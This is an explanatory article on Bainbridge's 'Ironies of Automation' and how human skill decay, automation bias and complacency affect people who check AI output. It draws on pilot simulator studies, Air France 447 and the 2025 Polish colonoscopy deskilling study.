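# The ironies of automation and whether people can still check AI

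## Bainbridge's argument

The ironies of automation are problems that arise when a machine takes over most of a job and a person stays on to watch it, correct it, or do the job when the machine cannot. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge named these problems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest tasks and takes away the practice that prepared them for those tasks.

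Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants, but many people now have a similar role with artificial intelligence. A program drafts a report, flags a suspicious patch on a scan or sorts job applications, and a human reviewer accepts, corrects or rejects the result. Reviewers can catch the program's mistakes only if they still know the work well enough to recognise them. A much-cited sign that this knowledge may fade is a 2025 report that Polish endoscopists, after they began using AI, found precancerous growths in a smaller share of the colonoscopies they did without it.

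### A paper about control rooms

Bainbridge, of University College London, studied how people think while they control industrial processes. Her paper is about process plants, where operators in a control room keep quantities such as temperature and pressure near their targets, with further examples from aircraft flight decks. In a plant of that period, a computer might handle normal running and shut-down, while people handled start-up and anything abnormal. The five-page paper contains no experiment of her own. She based her argument on other people's studies, her earlier research on operators, and things she had seen or heard of in plants.

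Bainbridge's paper appeared four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in the United States. According to Barry Strauch's *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), operator errors had contributed to the accident, and managers, designers and regulators responded by calling for human operators to be removed from such systems altogether. Bainbridge was one of several researchers who explained why that would not work.

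Bainbridge used "irony" in a dictionary sense, to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected". Later writers often use the word more loosely. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, attribute to her a definition of irony as a solution that expands a problem instead of solving it. That is close to her summary of her thesis about automation, but it is not her definition of the word.

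### From automation to training

The argument starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient and therefore automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks that the designer cannot automate. The designer does not choose these tasks to suit people's abilities, so the operator may end up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support for any of them.

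Automation also gives operators two new duties. They must monitor the automatic system, and when it goes wrong they must call someone more experienced or do the work themselves. A takeover happens when a person has to do the task because the automation has failed or someone has switched it off. The person needs manual skill to steady the process and knowledge to work out what is wrong. People maintain both through regular work, which the automation has removed. During a takeover, something is usually wrong with the process, so it needs unusual actions. Bainbridge concluded that the operator then needs more skill and a lighter load than average.

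Reliability makes this worse. Operators get plenty of practice at thinking about the process and controlling it in a plant with frequent alarms, but almost none in a plant where they rarely have to step in. Bainbridge therefore called it "perhaps the final irony" that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge did not claim that her argument holds everywhere. If stopping the process is cheap and simple, the machinery can stop itself and nobody has to take over. If a failure runs its course in seconds, no human can respond fast enough. She thought that a plant with such failures should not be built if it had no reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. The argument is strongest for processes that someone must keep running through a fault, such as flying an aircraft, and that leave the person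 at least a little time to act.

Bainbridge also argued that automation harmed morale. Operators who know they can take over have some reason for confidence. For those who don't, she wrote, the job is "very boring but very responsible", and offers no chance to gain the abilities that the responsibility demands. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process back to manual.

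### Five mechanisms

Several different things go wrong in this account, and they need not go wrong together.

Bainbridge wrote that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner's output swings around the target. An expert who has spent a long time watching may therefore take over as a beginner. They have to wait for the result of each action, and cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most readily what they use often. Bainbridge cited studies for the contrast between experts and beginners, but none for the decay of skills.

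Operators of an automated process can lose track of its current state. People who control a process themselves keep a running picture of it in their heads, which Bainbridge called working storage. It consists more of predictions and decisions than of raw readings. This picture takes time to build, so operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automation doesn't have that time, however skilled they are.

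Drawing on N. H. Mackworth's laboratory studies of watchkeeping, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. Alarms help, but someone has to notice when the alarm system breaks down. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

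The first operators of automated plants had previously run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported "some concern" that the new systems were "riding on their skills". Later operators would not have that experience, so they would never develop those skills. In her view, classroom teaching could not replace the experience, because this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked.

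Finally, the operator may be worse at the job than the machine they monitor. Companies install automatic control because it outperforms the operator, and then ask the operator to check it. Bainbridge considered this "an impossible task" in some settings.

Each mechanism leads to a prediction that evidence could contradict. In the table, "unaided performance" means how well a person does the task with the automation off.

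| Mechanism | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Decay of skill | Experienced people do worse unaided after a period with automation, and those who practise least lose most | Unaided performance holds steady through long periods with little practice |
| Missing knowledge of the current state | In the first minutes after a takeover, skilled people do worse than equally skilled colleagues who were in control all along; then they catch up | No gap in the first minutes |
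| Failing vigilance | People detect fewer faults as a watch goes on, and fewer when faults are rare | Detection stays level over time and across fault rates |
| A generation without the skill | People who trained with automation do worse unaided than equally experienced people who trained without it | Both groups do equally well unaided |
| A monitor weaker than the system | The further the system surpasses its monitor, the less the monitor's corrections improve the result | Much weaker monitors still remove more errors than they add |

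One bad takeover seldom shows which mechanism caused it. An operator who struggles all day probably lacks the skill, but one who struggles for five minutes and then does well probably lacked an up-to-date picture of the system. Experiments can also leave the mechanism unclear. Wickens and Kessel, whose work Strauch describes, found that people detected system failures better while controlling a system by hand than while monitoring an automated one. Either wandering attention or a poorer grasp of what the system was doing would explain that result.

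### Operators and reviewers

Bainbridge's operator has to think while the process keeps changing. Someone reviewing a drafted contract or a proposed diagnosis has a finished piece of work that doesn't change during the review, and can often look things up, ask a colleague or send it back. Bainbridge's own account suggests that this helps the reviewer, because she ended by observing that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure but are less effective under it. An employer can remove this advantage by requiring too many reviews, such as sixty approvals an hour.

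In the blog commentary *AI and the ironies of automation*, Friedrichsen applies Bainbridge's paper to office work with language models and asks whether the comparison is fair. Some parts of Bainbridge's argument do not carry over. Fine control of timing and force, for example, matters little to a person who reads text. Vigilance carries over in part. A reviewer must respond to every item, which is more engaging than watching an unchanging dial, but if only one item in several hundred contains an error, the reviewer is still searching for a rare event. The running picture also has a counterpart, because reviewers did not do the work that produced the output and may not know which alternatives came up.

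The rest of Bainbridge's argument applies almost unchanged to people who review AI output. Reviewers need to know the subject, but experienced people can lose that knowledge and beginners can fail to develop it. The difficulty of checking a system that is better than they are is a bigger problem for reviewers than for operators, because checking is a reviewer's whole job.

Bainbridge described a situation close to the reviewer's in a short passage on computers that give advice. She wrote that people who follow advice react more slowly and in a less integrated way than people who work out the sequence of actions themselves, and that they get no practice in being "intelligent". She also mentioned a study by A. R. Ephrath in which computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. A conscientious reviewer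 can thus add more work than the automation saves.

Some jobs combine the two roles. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist can use computer-aided detection, software that marks suspected growths on the screen. The endoscopist steers the instrument and searches the bowel, and also judges each mark the software makes. When the software is off, the patient depends on the endoscopist's ability to find growths unaided.

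### Deskilling, never-skilling, bias and complacency

Research since 1983 has given several of these problems their own names. In medicine, *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) defines deskilling as the loss of skills a person had already acquired, and never-skilling as a failure to develop essential ones. Deskilling has happened to a driver who once knew the city by heart but, after years of satellite navigation, cannot cross it without help. An example of never-skilling is a child who has always had a calculator and cannot do long division.

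The two are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that expertise varies within one person's practice, and that a doctor with long general experience may meet a condition he or she has hardly ever seen. The doctor is still a learner with that condition, and could fail to acquire a skill even late in a career.

People show automation bias when they follow a system's wrong advice, or miss something it failed to flag, because they rely on it. Psychologists call the first mistake an error of commission, as when a driver follows the navigation past a "road closed" sign. The second is an error of omission, as when a writer misses "form" typed instead of "from" because the spelling checker did not underline it.

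*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which people made both errors. Eighty students performed simulated flight tasks, and half of the students had an automated aid that announced events such as a gauge entering its red zone. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the instruments never were. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Yet the aided group responded correctly to more events overall, 88.67 compared with 83.68. People can rely too much on an aid and still do better with it than without it, at least when it is right as often as this one was.

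Automation complacency means checking a system less than its reliability warrants, whatever the outcome. If someone's phone misreads one receipt in twenty and they stop comparing the figures after the first week, they are complacent even in a month when every figure is right. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when other manual tasks compete for the operator's attention.

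### How later researchers judged the paper

Researchers who returned to the paper decades later mostly concluded that the problems remained. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (2012), Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues reviewed case studies from three fields that depend on technology. They found that the technology had become faster and more reliable, "but the ironies are still there". They added a new irony from cloud computing, where cheap computing power can make systems less dependable when developers use it to bypass company procedures. They also acknowledged that published or reported cases cannot show how widespread the problems are.

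Hollnagel and Dekker extend Bainbridge's approach to training, written procedures and design. They also name an assumption she had not addressed explicitly, that a machine can replace a person without changing anything else. Her argument gives a good reason to reject this assumption, since automation changes the work left to the operator.

Strauch, who had investigated accidents for the US National Transportation Safety Board, counted 1,800 scholarly works citing Bainbridge's paper by November 2016 and judged that the ironies it described were still unresolved. His main evidence is a series of accidents that resemble what Bainbridge predicted. In one, the captain and staff captain of a cruise ship entered unsuitable settings into the automatic navigation system and left the bridge. When the ship began to turn too sharply, the second mate switched the system off and steered by hand, which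 made the swings larger. The ship heeled 24 degrees, and 298 of the 4,454 people on board were injured.

The mate closely resembles Bainbridge's operator who makes the process oscillate, but his case illustrates missing knowledge of the current state better than deskilling. He did not know what settings his superiors had chosen, and nothing in Strauch's account suggests that the mate's steering had declined through disuse. The cause is also easy to mistake in another accident Strauch describes. The captain of a passenger aircraft that crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 let his airspeed fall too low while the autopilot flew the approach. He had failed two qualifying examinations earlier in his career, at least one of them before he had ever flown an aircraft with an autopilot. Automation had concealed an existing weakness. To establish deskilling, researchers need to know how well people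 performed before automation.

Strauch selected accidents that fit the argument, so his collection leaves out every takeover that went well. He also conceded that accidents had become rarer in aviation, oil refining and nuclear power. In 1983, two or three major air transport accidents a year were not unusual in the United States. When he wrote, the country's most recent fatal commercial jet crash was in 2013. He attributed the decline partly to better hardware and software, including systems that warn pilots of high ground and other aircraft.

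Bainbridge's argument is compatible with that record. Suppose automation fails *f* times a year and operators fail to rescue the situation in a share *p* of those cases, causing *f* × *p* accidents a year. She claims that *p* tends to rise as *f* falls. If a plant goes from ten failures a year to one, and the share of failed rescues rises from 10 to 50 per cent, accidents fall from one a year to one every two years, even though the operators have become much worse at taking over.

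## How skill fades when automation does the work

Operators get worse at taking over from automation partly because they lose skills they have stopped using. Psychologists call this skill decay and have studied it since the early twentieth century, mostly by training people and testing them again after a period without practice. Researchers in aviation have looked for the same loss in airline pilots, who now spend much of a flight supervising an autopilot.

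### From anticipation to correction

The experienced operators Bainbridge described needed few adjustments because they could predict the effect of each one. Prediction is especially important in an airliner because a large aircraft responds slowly to its controls, so a pilot who waits for the instruments to show an error will correct it late. In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) asked expert pilots how they fly by hand. They described detailed mental models that let them predict what the aircraft would do next and left most of their attention free for other things.

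Operators who stop practising find it harder to recall how the system responds to changes. Their predictions become less accurate, so they go back to making a change and waiting for the result. Bainbridge pointed out that each misjudged change then needs another to correct it, which adds to the workload while the operator is also trying to find out what has failed.

Forgetting how a process behaves does the most harm when a fault is unfamiliar. According to Bainbridge, operators work out a response to a new situation from what they know about how the process can behave. Operators who have forgotten much of this can still follow a written procedure, but they will struggle with a fault it does not cover.

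### How much people lose

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 178 results from studies with 8,719 participants in total. In a typical study, researchers trained a group, then tested it immediately and again after a period without practice. Arthur and colleagues expressed the loss as an effect size, which is the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation (a measure of the spread of scores within the group). An effect size of −1 means that the average person now scores lower than about 84 per cent of the group did just after training.

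Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, repeated the analysis with studies from the same period, but included only skills that involve movement. The table shows both sets of effect sizes, with the number of results behind each in brackets. Tatel's effect sizes are for accuracy of performance.

| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues, all skills | Tatel, skills involving movement |
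|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 0.02 (3) | included in the next row |
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| More than 365 days | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

For intervals of more than a year, the abstract of the 1998 paper gives an effect size of −1.4, although its table of results gives −1.27. An effect size of −1.4 means that the average participant scored lower than about 92 per cent of the group had scored just after training. The paper instead describes the average participant as performing at less than 92 per cent of their earlier level, which sounds like a much smaller loss.

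Neither column falls steadily. Half of the results in the 1998 analysis come from the first week, and only three come from beyond a year. Different studies used different tasks, so comparing two rows partly means comparing different tasks. Laboratory studies produced 88 per cent of the results.

Tatel then analysed a much larger collection, 1,352 effect sizes from 457 sources, and treated time as continuous. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month of little or no use, and speed by 0.06. In this model, accuracy is about half a standard deviation lower after three months and 1.18 lower after a year. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimates that people lose half the accuracy they gained in training after about six and a half months, and half the speed after about 13 months.

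These are averages over very different cases. The length of the gap explained only about 14 per cent of the variation between results for accuracy, and 5 per cent for speed. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which combined 111 effects from research on workplace training, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relationship with time. People lose skill when they stop practising, but an employer cannot work out how much a particular worker has lost just from the time since they last practised.

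### Which skills last

Arthur and colleagues found a larger loss in cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, than in physical ones (−1.15 compared with −0.75). Accuracy declined about three times as much as speed, so a person can still work quickly after a long break but make more mistakes. However, these comparisons combine studies with different gaps between training and retesting, and some of the difference may come from the length of the gap.

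Researchers disagree about whether people forget fixed sequences, such as preflight checks, faster than continuous tasks, such as keeping a pointer on a moving target. Earlier reviews concluded that they do. Arthur and colleagues found the reverse. Tatel found no difference in accuracy, but people retained continuous tasks better on measures that combined speed and accuracy. Tatel also found that people kept their accuracy better on real-world tasks than on artificial laboratory ones, which is mildly reassuring for professionals.

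How much skill people appear to lose may depend a great deal on the test conditions. The average loss was 0.94 when researchers retested people under the same conditions as in training, and 2.07 when the conditions changed. Taking over from automation in an emergency is more like the second case, since emergencies seldom resemble training. But only four results came from changed conditions, which is too few to estimate the size of the difference reliably.

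Extra practice during initial training appears to slow the loss of skill. Overlearning means continuing to practise a task after first doing it correctly. A soldier who needs ten attempts to reassemble a machine gun without an error and then does ten more has done 100 per cent overlearning. Arthur and colleagues called overlearning the most important influence on retention in the earlier literature, but their own analysis could barely test it because 148 of their 178 results included no information about it.

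Occasional use helps too. In Tatel's analysis, people who had some chances to perform a skill during the gap lost accuracy more slowly than people who had none. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations a month, which is most of the average monthly loss. The difference for speed was small and could have been due to chance.

Both findings suggest that these figures exaggerate the danger to experienced staff. Most of the studies tested people soon after they had learned a task, whereas a professional may have done it thousands of times. People who work with automation also haven't entirely stopped practising. Arthur and colleagues counted mental rehearsal as practice, so they left out studies in which participants rehearsed a task mentally during the gap. A pilot who watches the autopilot and thinks about what it should do next is rehearsing in much the same way, though not if their mind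 is elsewhere. Estimates of skill decay under automation therefore have to come from studies of people who use it.

### What happened to pilots

Ebbatson tested 66 pilots from one airline, with between 500 and 17,900 hours of flying experience, in a Boeing 737 simulator. Each pilot had to fly an approach through cloud in a crosswind with one engine shut down, without the autopilot, the automatic throttle or the display that shows pilots where to steer. The runway was still hidden at the lowest permitted height, so the pilot had to climb away. An examiner rated the flying, and the simulator recorded the aircraft's path and every movement of the controls.

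The examiners judged 78 per cent of the pilots to be flying at the standard the airline wanted. The other 22 per cent were tolerable but noticeably weaker, although all the pilots had just passed their regular licence check overall. Total flying hours did not predict any aspect of performance.

Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month kept a steadier airspeed on the way down, even after Ebbatson allowed for their total hours. The correlation was −0.44, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the differences in steadiness. It had no significant link with how well pilots kept to the correct path towards the runway, either sideways or vertically. The skill that seemed to suffer without practice was therefore airspeed control, which is dangerous to lose because an aircraft that flies too slowly can stall.

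Ebbatson concluded that recent practice mattered more than hand-flying experience over a whole career. That is true of airspeed, but the evidence favors recent practice less clearly for how pilots moved the controls. The thesis reports twelve significant links with recent practice and six with career experience, but the probabilities it gives for recent practice fit a one-sided statistical test, which is more lenient than a two-sided one. Applying the two-sided test to both leaves only five of the twelve links with recent practice, including the one with airspeed.

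The direction of causation is also uncertain. Pilots have some choice about when to switch the autopilot off, and those who fly well by hand may switch it off more often. Ebbatson tested each pilot once, so the results cannot show that anyone's skill had declined.

Two later studies compared pilots whose work gave them different amounts of practice. In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) had 57 Airbus pilots fly a 45-minute simulated approach and landing, and found that practice and training made a significant difference. Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) compared short-haul and long-haul pilots on an instrument approach and found that the long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience, experience on the aircraft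 type or time since flight school.

This comparison partly avoids the problem in Ebbatson's study, since a pilot's schedule limits practice regardless of the pilot's preferences. But it measures the effect of flying infrequently more than that of automation, because short-haul crews use autopilots too. Ebbatson noted that they typically fly four or more flights a day, while a long-haul pilot may fly only six or eight a month and handle the controls on just some of them. *Flying the Needles* recommends mixed schedules as well as extra training, which makes sense if a shortage of landings causes much of the skill loss.

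In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' skills at controlling the aircraft by hand and scanning the instruments were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with cognitive tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on these tasks.

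Casner and colleagues seem to contradict the other studies because they asked a different question. Graders can judge a pilot's control acceptable even when simulator recordings show differences in precision, and Ebbatson's pilots also had to cope with a failed engine. Keeping airspeed steady is also partly a mental task, since a pilot has to predict how the aircraft will respond and remember to check the speed while attending to other things. Together, the studies suggest that pilots keep basic control for a long time, lose some precision, and have most difficulty with the mental work that automation has taken over. This fits the larger cognitive losses that Arthur and colleagues found. It is also the more worrying pattern for people who check AI output, because nearly all their work is cognitive.

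None of these studies measured the same pilots before and after they began to rely on automation. The cognitive weaknesses Casner and colleagues found could be due to deskilling, but some of the pilots may never have been good at those tasks.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the final report of the French accident investigation bureau (2012), ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the co-pilot at the controls had to fly by hand at about 35,000 feet. He pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

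The accident closely matches Bainbridge's description of a takeover because the pilots had to steady the aircraft and diagnose the fault at the same time. The aircraft was also harder to fly than usual because the loss of reliable speed readings had disabled its automatic stall protection.

The accident is much weaker evidence that the pilots had lost a skill. The investigators found that the co-pilots had received no high-altitude training in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed, so this part of the accident is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling. The crew also did not clearly understand what the aircraft was doing. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became too low for the system to treat as valid, and it could start again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose, which even a well-practised pilot might have misread.

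One crash is not enough to separate these causes, because nobody knows how the same co-pilot would have flown with more recent practice. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and kept control. But the accident shows that a crew may have little time to recover from a poor start, and that pilots can meet every official training requirement and still be unprepared to take over in a particular situation.

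### Decay that users do not notice

Macnamara, Berber and colleagues applied this research to AI in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development without performers' awareness?* (2024). They argued that AI assistance may speed up the loss of skill among experts, slow learning among beginners, and keep both groups from noticing. People usually notice that they have lost skill when their results get worse. An AI assistant can keep the results good while the person's ability declines, so a radiologist whose software catches what she misses may have no reason to think she is missing more.

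The argument is plausible, but Macnamara and colleagues did not test it with an experiment. They drew mainly on earlier research into automation and skill, and called for studies of AI itself. Research on disuse supports their claim that people lose skills they stop practising, and the pilot studies add that people who rarely fly by hand tend to do it less well. Neither supports the further claim that AI assistance makes skills fade faster than disuse does. To test that, researchers would have to compare people who use an assistant with people who have stopped doing the task altogether.

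In the best figures from aviation, however, most pilots were well aware of the risk to their skills, at least in general terms. When Ebbatson asked the 66 pilots whether flying a highly automated aircraft had affected their manual skills, 77 per cent said their skills had deteriorated, 16 per cent saw no effect, and 7 per cent thought they had improved. The pilots could still have misjudged how far their skills had declined. They also have an advantage that many users of AI lack, because they regularly fly in a simulator in front of an examiner, who can switch the automation off. An office worker who uses an assistant for every report may go for years without seeing what their unaided work looks like.

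A direct test would measure people's unaided performance before they started using AI and again some months later, compare them with similar people who kept working without it, and ask both groups how well they thought they had done. The 2025 Polish colonoscopy study did one part of this by comparing unaided results from before and after AI was introduced.

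## The Polish colonoscopy study of 2025

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared how often experienced Polish doctors found adenomas in colonoscopies done without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. The rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. As far as they knew, no earlier study had suggested that exposure to AI might harm outcomes that matter to patients. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its cause is much less certain because other things changed at the clinics in the same months.

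### Colonoscopy and the adenoma detection rate

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer over several years. The doctor can remove them during the examination, so colonoscopy can prevent cancer as well as find it.

Adenomas are easy to miss. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist at Temple University, told GI & Hepatology News that doctors miss such a polyp either because it never comes into clear view or because they do not notice it when it does. Computer-aided detection (CADe) helps directly only with the second problem. The Polish clinics' system draws a green box on the live video around anything that might be a polyp.

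Clinics cannot directly count the adenomas a doctor misses, because nobody knows how many each patient has. Instead, they use the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. If two doctors see similar patients, the one with a much lower rate is probably missing more adenomas, but the rates are hard to compare when their patients differ.

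A doctor's ADR matters because it predicts the patient's risk of cancer. Corley, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death*, analysed 314,872 colonoscopies by 136 gastroenterologists in California, whose ADRs ranged from 7.4 to 52.5 per cent. They counted cancers diagnosed between six months and ten years after a colonoscopy. For each additional percentage point in the doctor's ADR, the patient's risk of such a cancer was 3 per cent lower. The relationship also held for diagnostic colonoscopies, which doctors do because of symptoms or an abnormal test. These most resemble the colonoscopies in the Polish study.

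If that relationship applied to a lasting fall of six points, the risk would rise by about 20 per cent, since 1 ÷ 0.97⁶ is 1.20. This is only an illustration, because Corley and colleagues compared different doctors over many years, and a doctor whose rate dips for three months may not put patients at the same risk as one whose rate is always low.

Evidence from Poland suggests that a doctor's initial detection rate also matters. In *Adenoma Detection Rates by Physicians and Subsequent Colorectal Cancer Risk* (2025), Pilonis and colleagues followed 485,615 people after screening colonoscopies by 789 doctors. Among patients of doctors who initially found adenomas in fewer than 26 per cent of colonoscopies, there were 31.8 colorectal cancers per 100,000 people a year if the doctor's rate later improved, and 40.7 if it did not. Among patients of doctors who started above 26 per cent, improvement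 made no detectable difference to cancer rates. The detection rate of the doctors Budzyń and colleagues studied fell from just above 26 per cent to clearly below it, although a threshold from screening may not apply exactly to patients with symptoms.

### How the researchers made the comparison

The four clinics were taking part in ACCEPT, a trial that tests whether AI improves colonoscopy in cancer screening. They introduced the software between 25 November and 14 December 2021. From then on, it switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The schedule also applied to patients who came for diagnostic colonoscopies, whose records Budzyń and colleagues later used for their own study.

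The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before clinics introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each clinic after AI was introduced, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. They also excluded some groups of patients, such as those with inflammatory bowel disease or a growth that doctors already knew about, and any doctor who did not perform colonoscopies in both periods. That left 19 endoscopists, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

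| | Before AI | After AI, software off | After AI, software on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Colonoscopies with at least one adenoma | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| ADR | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate was 28.4 per cent (226 ÷ 795) before AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent (145 ÷ 648) afterwards. This is an absolute fall of 6.0 percentage points and a relative fall of about 21 per cent (6.0 ÷ 28.4). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, 39 more than they did.

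The 95 per cent confidence interval for the absolute fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a small drop to a loss of more than a third of the earlier rate. The underlying test also treats every colonoscopy as independent, although the same 19 doctors performed them all.

Budzyń and colleagues then adjusted for the patients' age and sex and for differences between the doctors' usual rates, which gave an odds ratio of 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. Odds are the number of colonoscopies with an adenoma divided by the number without, so this ratio means a 31 per cent fall in the odds, not in the ADR. The earlier odds were 226 to 569, or 0.40. Multiplying them by 0.69 gives 0.27, or a rate of about 21.5 per cent, so the adjustment barely changed the result.

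### What the doctors still found

The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy after AI was introduced (0.063 on average) as before (0.062). Advanced adenomas are large or look more abnormal under a microscope, and they are the most likely to become cancer. The average for all adenomas fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance and was entirely in less advanced adenomas. The doctors found six cancers in the earlier period and eight in the later one.

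Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist at the University of Pennsylvania, called the cancer figures reassuring in UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*. She explained that cancers and large polyps are much easier to see than small growths. But the reassurance is limited, because advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could have missed a fall or rise of almost half.

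Another result is harder to explain by deskilling. Among patients with at least one adenoma, doctors found an average of 1.91 before and 1.92 after. If doctors had overlooked more adenomas at random, they would also have missed some in patients who had several, and this average should have fallen. It would stay about the same if fewer of the later patients had adenomas at all, or if doctors occasionally lapsed for a whole examination. The uncertainty is large, about a third of an adenoma in either direction, so this is only weak evidence.

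### Differences between clinics and doctors

The unaided ADR fell at all four clinics, but by very different amounts. The later figures in this table follow from the totals Budzyń and colleagues published.

| Clinic | Before AI | After AI, software off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
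| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

Clinics 1 and 3 account for about four fifths of the drop in detections, and Clinic 2 hardly changed. The detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five female endoscopists, while among the 14 men it fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance. Most doctors had a lower rate afterwards, and four had a higher one.

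The figures for individual doctors mean very little because each doctor contributed, on average, only about 42 colonoscopies to the earlier period and 34 to the later one. A doctor's rate could easily move by ten points with no change in ability. Bhuta made the same objection, and said his own rate might vary by 8 per cent or more by chance in such a small dataset.

The clinic totals are also a reason to question how patients entered the study. Each clinic contributed between 197 and 201 colonoscopies to the earlier period, a remarkably even split for a study meant to include every eligible procedure over three months. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, noted that the article gives little detail about how patients were selected. She could not tell whether all the later patients had been randomly assigned to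 colonoscopy without AI.

### Did the patients change?

The later patients had a median age of 59, down from 62, and 45.4 per cent were men, up from 38.0 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues pointed out that the larger share of men should have raised the ADR, because men have more adenomas. But the lower age should have reduced it, and age had a much stronger effect in this study. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8 per cent of younger ones. Even so, a fall of five percentage points in the share of older patients would lower the overall rate by only about one point.

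In *Research suggests doctors might quickly become dependent on AI* (2025), an NPR report published by Michigan Public, Johan Hulleman, who studies how people rely on AI, suggested that differences such as the patients' age might explain the result. Age alone probably doesn't, since the fall was as large after adjusting for age. But the adjustment only separated patients under 60 from the rest, so a drop in average age within either group could still have lowered the rate.

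Unrecorded differences between patients are a bigger concern. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37 per cent of patients. Someone who returns for a check after earlier adenomas is more likely to have new ones than someone with a change in bowel habits, and the researchers could not fully adjust for this without knowing why each patient had the colonoscopy.

### The suspension of screening

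Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, weeks after the clinics had introduced AI, so the suspension covered most of the study's later period. The clinics used the free capacity to take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that this increase in workload might have lowered the detection rate by tiring the doctors or leaving them less time. But the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies. If the doctors had moved time from screening to diagnostic patients, their total workload may have risen much less, or not at all.

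Doctors do most of their searching while withdrawing the endoscope, so a short withdrawal time could be a sign of rushing. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal times. Zhou considered this an important gap because withdrawal time can strongly affect the ADR.

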